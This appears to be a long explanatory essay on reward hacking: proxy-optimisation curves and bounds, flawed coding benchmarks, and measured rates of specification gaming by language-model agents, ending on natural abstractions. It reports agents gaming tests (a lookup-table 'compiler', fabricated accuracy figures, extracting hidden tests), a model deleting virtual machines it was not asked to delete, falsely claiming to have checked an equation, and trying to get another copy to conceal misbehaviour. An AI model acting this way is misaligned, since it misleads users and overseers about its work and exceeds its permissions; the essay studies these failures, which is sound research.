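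Researchers trained policies in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated networks of up to 512 states, to measure how often optimizing a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. This happened in 19.3 percent of the experiments, counting drops of any size. The proxies were random mixtures of the true reward and another reward, not rewards a designer would choose. The result shows that such reversals are common, but it isn't an estimate of how often they occur in real training.

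Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer sets an upper limit on the angle, and training stops when the proxy rises so slowly per unit of change in occupancy that some true reward within that limit could be falling. With a limit of 38 degrees, the rule would stop the robot at 60 percent attic and 40 percent kitchen, which is the right place to stop. But it would also stop there if the attic were truly worth 4 and the kitchen 1, a smaller error of 27 degrees, and the owner would get 2.8 instead of 4. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

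### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers have measured the rise and fall directly in language models. The main difficulty is that people would have to judge an enormous number of answers, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They treated the large model's score as the true reward and a small model's score as the proxy.

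The simplest way to use a proxy is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the company sends the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues measured the pressure by the *KL divergence* between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀,

KL = Σ π(y) ln [ π(y)/π₀(y) ],

where the sum covers all possible answers y. It is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as the new one concentrates on answers that were rare before. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed the curve

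R = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The term ad is the benefit of choosing answers with higher scores, and bd² is the cost of choosing answers the proxy overrates.

If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.4d, so the curve peaks at d = 2.5. The KL divergence there is 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
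|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values, 100 samples give 94 percent of the maximum gain, and 60,000 samples still give 93 percent. The gain would fall back to zero at d = 5, or roughly 200 billion samples. Best-of-n applies mild optimization pressure because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

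Because Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several on results with up to 1,000 samples, they also tested it on a new experiment with up to 60,000, which it predicted well. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(a − b ln d), and needed a much larger KL divergence both to reach the peak and to pass it. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't mean the same pressure under different methods. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

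These experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, so the values of a and b cannot be reliably applied to current models. The curve's general shape has held up in later tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. That study measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, and the curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic.

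Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a clean formula. They prove that if true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't pick out exceptional answers. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. The policy can do no better than the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.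 If p is 1, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the second limit by 37 percent, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the people, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 samples per question. The highest gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation between training sets, though ln M without the square root explained 99.0 percent. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when noise reversed 33.6 percent of the labels. The practical advice is to let a policy move further from its starting point as the number of comparisons grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The formula is a ceiling on the gain, so it doesn't predict how much true reward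 falls if a company moves the policy too far.

Both sets of experiments used one large network to stand in for people and other networks to imitate it. They measured how the imitation fails as a system is optimized more heavily against it. The experiments treated the large network's scores as the true reward even where they differ from human judgment, so reward as judged by real people could start to fall earlier than the curves show.

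### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers usually choose a proxy that seems to match the goal in the behaviour they have seen or imagined. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is greater than zero, over the situations and actions that occur under some *reference policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

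In one traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. When everyone drives normally, a higher average speed goes with a shorter commute. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that cars trained to maximise average speed may block the ramps onto the motorway, which keeps the traffic already on it moving fast while everyone else waits.

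This definition is more useful than hackability for deciding whether to train on a proxy. It rules out absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and it doesn't treat a policy as a failure just because it is imperfect. But it depends heavily on the reference policy, since a policy that drives better than a bad driver may still drive badly.

It also leads to a guarantee. Measure the proxy z and the true reward t in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. A correlation of r means that

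z = rt + √(1 − r²) v,

where v is the part of the proxy that has no correlation with the true reward. Suppose a new policy raises the average of z by g and the average of t by T. In the worst case, much of g comes from v. But the average of v can rise by at most √χ², where

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀

compares the new policy's occupancy μ with the reference policy's occupancy μ₀ over all situations and actions. It follows that g ≤ rT + √((1 − r²)χ²), and therefore

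T ≥ [ g − √((1 − r²)χ²) ] / r.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend maximising the proxy gain minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty grows as the correlation between the proxy and the true reward weakens.

Suppose r is 0.8, proxy scores follow a bell curve, and the company discards all but the highest-scoring answers.

| Answers kept | Proxy gain (g) | χ² | Guaranteed true gain (T) |
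|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 9 | −0.06 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | −4.13 |

A correlation of 0.8 is high by most standards, but it no longer guarantees any improvement once the company keeps only the top tenth. The negative figures mean that the answers could get worse, not that they will. If the true reward also follows a bell curve and rises steadily with the proxy, keeping the top hundredth raises the average true reward by about 2.1. But the correlation alone can't rule out rare, very large errors like those in the job applicants' test scores.

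Most companies that train language models penalise the KL divergence instead. In the table, the KL divergence rises from 0.7 for the top half to 4.6 for the top hundredth, while χ² rises from 1 to 99. A KL penalty therefore penalises a policy much less for concentrating on a few rare answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early.

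The usual penalty also compares only the probabilities of actions, not the situations they lead to. A car that turns off the motorway one second earlier than usual changes one action but may spend the next hour somewhere else. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model. Penalising changes in occupancy, which measures how often each situation arises, gave better true reward in all four. The results also tended to depend less on the exact size of the penalty with χ² than with the KL divergence.

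The designer still has to supply r, which she can't calculate without knowing the true reward. She can estimate it by having people judge a sample of ordinary behaviour, but the estimate may be wrong. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, therefore train a policy against every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. At each step they calculate which of these rewards would be worst for the current policy, and then improve the policy on that one. This gives a tighter guarantee,

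T ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

In the example, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.25 to 0.28 for the top half and from 0.29 to 0.31 for the top quarter, but the guarantee still ends at the same point. Neither version guarantees a gain for a policy that enters situations the reference policy never visits, because the correlation does not limit how bad those situations could be.

In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' method had consistently higher worst-case reward than the penalty method. This is partly to be expected, since their method maximises worst-case reward. Their policies also had a higher and steadier average reward over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and waiting time. It shows the designer which weights would do the most damage, and she may know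 that some of them are unrealistic.

Staying close to a reference policy helps little if no good one exists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead repair the proxy. They train a policy on it, ask people to compare that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and learn a correction to add to the proxy. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, their method mainly lowers the score of the worse behaviour instead of raising the score of the better one. On a set of tests known for reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. They note that a proxy can produce a very bad policy even when only a few of its scores need correcting.

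### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

All these results treat a difference between proxy and true reward as something to limit. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that this is too simple for *policy gradient* training, the standard method for language models. In the simplest case, each possible answer has its own adjustable score inside the model, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. Training changes that score at a rate of

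π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward, and V the model's current average reward. An answer gains if it is better than average, but it gains slowly if the model seldom writes it.

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and 79 bad ones −1 each. At first the model writes the mediocre answer 20 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent, so the average reward is −0.62. The upward push on an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer gains more than 17 times as fast, and because probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer becomes rarer. By the time the model writes the mediocre answer 99 percent of the time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the model hardly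 ever writes the best answer, so the upward push on the best answer is hundreds of times weaker than at the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in learning the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough to begin with.

Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. The average reward falls to −0.98, only the best answer scores above that average, and training moves straight towards the best answer. The error helps, because the model learns the best answer sooner than it would from the true reward.

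If the proxy gives a common but bad answer 0.8, the model can get stuck on it in the same way, even though the proxy still ranks the best answer first. This is not reward hacking in the usual sense, because a policy that fully maximised the proxy would give the best answer. The more familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most published examples of reward hacking involve scores that are too high.

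Other errors make almost no difference. If a bad answer should score −1 and the proxy gives it −0.7, it is still below the starting average of −0.62 and will usually become rarer. An error on an answer the model almost never writes also has little effect for a limited time. In the proof, the longer training lasts, the smaller the answer's starting probability must be for the error to stay harmless, and the required probability shrinks exponentially. A very rare answer with a very high score can therefore be harmless in a short training run, but a long search can still end up finding it.

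Shang and colleagues' proofs describe a much simpler system than a real language model, so they tested one practical consequence on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each prompt set two requirements, for example that the answer start with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier than the other, the model trained with half points sometimes learned only the easy one, while the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Half points also worked in some cases where the all-or-nothing reward failed, so neither is always better and it makes sense to try both.

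### Why accuracy doesn't rank reward models

Companies usually compare reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of test cases in which the model scores the better answer above the worse ones. Shang and colleagues tested how well this predicts training results. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, and measured true reward with another reward model. They also tested a modified accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answers still score below the language model's average. The modified version usually predicted the improvement from training better, but its correlation with that improvement was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

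The 81 answers in the earlier example show why accuracy can mislead. They form 159 pairs in which one answer is truly better than the other. Reward model A scores the mediocre answer the same as the bad ones, which is a beneficial error, but it therefore ranks only 80 pairs correctly. Reward model B scores every answer correctly except one bad answer, which it gives a score of 1.1, and it ranks 157 pairs correctly. Suppose the company uses each model for best-of-n sampling.

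| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 50% | 99% |
| Average true reward, best of 5 | −0.56 | 0.20 |
| Average true reward, best of 500 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

With five samples, model B is better, because the overrated answer rarely appears and B scores the mediocre answer above the bad ones. With 500 samples, the overrated answer appears 99 percent of the time, and B selects it each time. Model A then selects the best answer equally often. If the language model could never write the best answer, A would be useless at any number of samples.

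Ranking accuracy weights every test pair equally, but the harm depends on which answers the language model can produce and how hard the company searches among them. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deploying it. For the email company, this means having people read its language model's answers after training, because a wrongly scored answer may be too rare before training to appear in any test of the reward model.

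## How do current AI systems game their specifications?

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, and her colleagues keep a list of AI systems that satisfied their stated objective in a way nobody intended. In one early case, engineers wanted a robot arm to place a red block on top of a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another case, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it kept circling to hit the same targets and didn't finish the race.

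Those agents learned only from a reward. Language models can also read instructions, and people now use them for programming, customer service and research, where a test or another model often checks the result. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation but the model's developers or users didn't intend it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example in which a language model evaluated the explanations of a system whose job was to find defects. A revised prompt made the system use the evaluator's preferred vocabulary, and the share of its explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but its precision at finding defects didn't change.

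Most of the evidence comes from programming, where the intended concept is correct code and the criterion is whether the code passes a set of tests. Incorrect code can pass the tests, and correct code can fail them.

### Tests that accept bad code

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how much bad code a set of tests lets through. They gave 30 tasks to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. The tasks ranged from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature, and it could keep using the tests to improve its program. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, as a real user would. The specification required these combinations, and for every task a reference program passed both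 sets of tests.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. Its 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size predicts the gap only loosely, but on tasks of more than 25,000 lines the worst gap was 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

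In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the machine. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers there. This passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run chose the table because it selected candidates by their score on the visible tests.

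Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One agent built a database program that could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. It passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden tests, because the part that grouped rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues say this agent wasn't deliberately cheating, but the 65-point gap between the two scores counts as reward hacking by their measure.

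Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, raised it by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed it on several others. On those other tasks, the agents probably couldn't write the program whichever tests they saw. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how often agents cheat, though it is a good measure of how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the code.

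### Tests that reject good code

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI models' programming ability. It has 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a bug and writes a fix, which is then checked with tests the model can't see. Three experts checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent, or 82 problems:

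- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that the description didn't mention. One test called a new function by a particular name, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault, but the original programmers had repaired three at once, and the tests checked all three.
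- The remaining 5.1 percent had various other faults.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones a model often failed. But 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 percent.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems of this kind that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. All the models that OpenAI checked could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some problems, so their training data had included at least part of the set. Passing an unfair test may be better evidence that the answer was in a model's training data than that the model can program.

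OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited that set and found that about 30 percent of its 731 public problems were also broken, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

### How often models game a task

Researchers can also use a faulty test to check whether a model games its specification. In two of their eight settings, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Correct code fails that test, so a model whose code passes every test has fitted the code to the mistake. The other six settings give models similar opportunities to game the specification.

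| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Programming (easy and hard problems) | Passing all the tests, including the wrong one |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Customer service | Sending angry customers the rating link less often than friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email that recommends a rival assistant, more often than a similar email about another product |
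| Multiple choice, with the scoring revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader is said to favour |
| Multiple choice, with a reward | Choosing a harmful action linked to a high reward |

Every leading model tested gamed its specifications at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, did so least often. xAI and Anthropic, which developed these models, have since released newer ones.

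Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with versions of the same models that had been taught to reason through problems by reinforcement learning. The trained version gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. These are relative increases, so a model that gamed 10 percent of the time before this training would do so 13 to 27 percent of the time afterwards. Averaged across models, the increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Part of the increase may come from greater skill, since some of the models without this training couldn't get far enough in harder settings, such as data entry, to game them.

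*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports a much larger difference. Thaman tested thirteen models on tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs, in an environment with shortcuts like those in many real test systems. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. The two models share the same base but differ in all their later training, which consisted mainly of imitating examples for V3 and of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. Thaman calls the comparison observational because it doesn't measure one model before and after reinforcement learning, though Zhao and colleagues cite it as an increase caused by reinforcement learning.

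The gap between the two models is too large to be chance, since the 95 percent confidence intervals are 0.1 to 2.6 percent and 10.0 to 18.5 percent. The breakdown by type of task is less reliable. Thaman reports a rate of 0.4 percent for V3 on one type, but the paper describes so few runs per type that a single exploit would give a rate above 1 percent.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't affect every model the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also includes it, exploited none of Thaman's standard tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to induce reward hacking with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned it very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

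### One model, three time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same tools. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

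The result depends on how METR treats those attempts. Suppose a model tries a 20-hour task ten times, solves it without cheating four times, fails twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 4 out of 10 if METR counts cheating as failure, 4 out of 6 if it discards the attempts with cheating, and 8 out of 10 if it counts cheating as success. The model's time horizon is probably below 20 hours in the first case and above 20 hours in the other two.

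| Attempts with cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 67% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 80% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer notes in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

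If METR identified every cheating attempt correctly, the top and bottom rows bound what the model can do without cheating. Counting every task where it cheated as a failure is too strict, because the model might have solved some of them without cheating, and counting them all as successes is too generous. Discarding them is fair only if the model cheats as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. METR found that discarding them left no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

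All three figures also depend on which attempts METR recognises as cheating. An exploit that nobody notices counts as a success in every row.

### Where honest work ends

A system that detects cheating is a classifier, so it needs a definition of cheating, and that definition can be wrong. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studies agents working on old versions of open-source software whose real fixes exist in later versions, and distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate ways of finding those fixes. Gui counts routine browsing of a project's history as honest, even if it reveals the fix, because engineers do this all the time. Deliberately looking for later versions counts as cheating, and searching the rest of the computer for a copy counts as more serious cheating.

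Gui also counts it as honest when a model writes out the fix from memory, because the model already knew it when the task began. OpenAI treats the same behaviour as contamination that makes the score meaningless. The two positions are compatible, because Gui is checking whether the agent went outside its task and OpenAI is checking whether the score measures programming ability. Using either definition for the other purpose will give the wrong answer.

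A precise definition makes detection easier but can still be wrong. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted hidden solutions and bugs in text-based games so that a program could record with certainty whether an agent had exploited one. The program flags any agent that opens the solution file, even if the agent is only being thorough and then ignores what it finds. Thaman's automatic rules had a similar weakness. When people checked 50 flagged runs, they rejected the flags on three, in which the agent had listed a folder's contents but hadn't used them.

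People also checked 50 runs that Thaman's rules hadn't flagged and found no exploits. With a sample that small, the result is still compatible with exploits in almost 6 percent of unflagged runs. The rules flagged 6.5 percent of runs on average. In 1,000 runs, about 61 of the 65 flagged ones would be real exploits, and there could be another 54 among the 935 unflagged ones. The true exploit rate could therefore be as high as 11 or 12 percent.

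*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting gaming in programming tasks: hidden tests, a language model that judges the agent's work, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, though people most need help with the ambiguous ones. Hidden tests added very little. They can show that code is wrong, but not whether the agent cheated or made a mistake.

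Benchmarks differ in the shortcuts they offer and in how they define gaming, so their rates aren't comparable. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted exploitable shortcuts in data-analysis tasks and judged that seven leading agents had gamed 57.1 percent of runs, about four times the highest rate in Thaman's main results. Even within one benchmark, a single figure can mislead. In Roth and colleagues' games, the model GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60 percent of trials but a hidden solution in 10 percent. For o3, the figures were 0 and 29.1 percent.

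### Faulty test, misread instruction or knowing disregard

Common explanations for a model gaming a test are that the test may be faulty, that the model may have inferred the user's intention incorrectly, or that it may have inferred the intention correctly but did not act on it. Each explanation suggests a different remedy.

When Thaman closed the obvious gaps in the test, for example by keeping answers out of reach and making the checks stricter, exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Any organisation that runs such tests should therefore start by closing these gaps. But a faulty test only gives models the opportunity to take a shortcut. It doesn't explain why, in the same environment, some models took it in more than a tenth of cases and others never did.

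Clearer instructions sometimes reduce gaming, as we would expect if the model had misread the original ones. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' data-entry setting, telling models to skip a task they couldn't do brought the gaming rate below 3 percent for every model except Grok, which fell to 7 percent. Forbidding invalid sales brought the rate in the sales setting close to zero. Many of these models had apparently lacked a clear rule or a permitted way to report failure.

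Elsewhere, clear instructions did much less. Explicitly forbidding models to fit their code to particular tests changed the programming results only slightly. Roth and colleagues found that banning exploits lowered the exploit rate for all five models they tried, but never to zero. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 points. The remaining cases are hard to attribute to a misunderstanding, unless the models didn't recognise that the ban covered what they were doing.

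Models tend to exploit shortcuts more often on harder tasks, which is also evidence that misreading isn't the whole explanation. When Roth and colleagues made their puzzles harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses, most models exploited the planted shortcuts more often. Thaman made the honest solution longer, typically 23 steps instead of 12, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9 to 22.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If a model had merely misunderstood which methods were allowed, there is no obvious reason for it to exploit shortcuts more often on hard tasks, although it may work on them for longer and so have more chances to find one.

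Haste doesn't explain much of the gaming either, because more time to reason doesn't seem to reduce it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared gamed slightly more often on a high reasoning setting than on a low one, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them.

The most direct evidence of knowing disregard is what models write while they reason. Among the models that show their reasoning, 72 percent of the exploits Thaman recorded came with an explicit justification. One model, which had to train a classifier and report its accuracy, noticed that the checker tested only the report's format. It made up plausible figures and described this as a practical decision to prioritise a valid submission under time pressure, not as cheating. The agents in *BAITBENCH* went further and often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

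Written reasoning is limited evidence because it can leave out what influenced the answer, and the other 28 percent of the exploits Thaman reports came with no justification. Omissions are also hard to interpret. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned much less often than its predecessor that it was being tested, which could mean either that it recognized fewer tests or that it mentioned fewer of the ones it recognized.

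OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attributes most of the model's misbehaviour in coding work to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. In one example that fits this account, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking, which may have destroyed unsaved work.

In another of OpenAI's examples, the model updated a research draft to say that it had computed and checked an equation. According to OpenAI's monitoring system, which reads the model's reasoning, the model knew that it hadn't. METR adds that the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A clearer instruction might have saved the virtual machines, but a misread instruction doesn't explain the false claim about the equation or the attempts to conceal misbehaviour.

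## Do more capable models learn the intended concept?

Language models apparently have concepts such as checking. A spam filter has nothing like that concept, so it couldn't have made GPT-5.6 Sol's false claim about checking an equation. If models acquire human concepts as they become more capable, engineers may not have to define those concepts, but they would still need to find the right one inside the model and make the model act on it.

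### Smiling faces and happiness

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, objected that a superintelligent machine built this way would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such a machine would recognise expressions better than any human and wouldn't be fooled by smiley faces.

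In the 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that telling two things apart is easier than deciding which category they belong to. A capable machine can tell a molecular smiley face from a photograph of a smiling child. It can also tell that a smile on a badly burned face is unusual, but most people would want that smile to count, so noticing that a case is unusual doesn't settle whether it falls under the concept.

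He supports this by counting the possible concepts. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and a concept can include or exclude each one, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to that number. With only three pixels, there are eight possible images and 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Labels for five of the images leave eight concepts that fit. For each of the other three images, four of these concepts include it and four exclude it. The labels therefore give no information about the remaining images unless the learner already favours some concepts over others, a preference that computer scientists call an *inductive bias*.

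Yudkowsky thinks concepts like happiness are especially hard to learn because people draw their boundaries according to what they value. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long dispute. A machine couldn't learn whether ending her life support was murder from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case wouldn't have affected how the pictures were labelled.

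The counting argument is correct, but it applies equally to dogs and chairs, which networks now recognise well. How serious the problem is depends on which concepts real networks tend to learn, and we can't find that out by counting. Yudkowsky also compared Hibbard's plan to making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. AlphaZero later learned chess in a roughly similar way, from games against itself, although it also searches ahead. But chess is an easy case because its rules define winning exactly, even in positions nobody has seen before.

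### Concepts that many learners share

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) offers a reason for optimism about inductive bias. He suggests that most of the abstract concepts people use are natural, because the physical world allows short summaries. A balloon contains an enormous number of gas molecules, each with its own position and speed, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict almost anything that happens a metre away. Wentworth argues that science couldn't work as it does unless such summaries were often available, and that very different kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same ones.

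If he is right, a word can point to a concept without defining it. Suppose a learner has sorted the things it has seen into 50 clusters without using labels. One labelled apple is then enough to attach the word "apple" to a cluster, because the learner only has to choose among 50 candidates instead of every possible way of dividing up the objects. Wentworth thinks definitions represent clusters poorly, because a cluster has a centre and a spread but no sharp edge.

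A common objection is that safety may depend on those edges. Suppose one learner counts a plant as a tree if it is over 5 metres tall, another requires 6 metres, and they agree about 98 percent of existing plants. If a company earns money for every tree that the first learner counts, and short plants are cheaper to grow, it will grow plants just over 5 metres tall, and the second learner will reject all of them. Two systems can therefore classify existing things almost identically and still disagree about nearly everything that one of them produces.

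Wentworth is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but he is less sure that human values are. A review, *Natural Abstractions*, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical account of them, and criticises the project's progress and its relevance to AI safety. In reply, Wentworth conceded that he had been too quick to assume that the summaries would always be short.

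Some evidence suggests that AI models converge as they improve. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable language models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more of the same mistakes, which also suggests convergence, though not always on the right answer. But all these models learned from text and pictures that people made, so they may be converging on human descriptions of the world rather than on the world's structure. Distinguishing the two would require learners with very different training data. Either kind of convergence would be good enough for a spam filter on ordinary mail, but the difference would matter in situations that people have never described.

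### Having a concept and being guided by it

Current language models handle many human concepts well. GPT-4, for instance, usually judged correctly whether one sentence follows from another, even when its instructions gave a slightly wrong definition of "follows". Some critics conclude that Yudkowsky was wrong about the main difficulty. They argue that a machine that understands happiness won't confuse it with molecular smiley faces.

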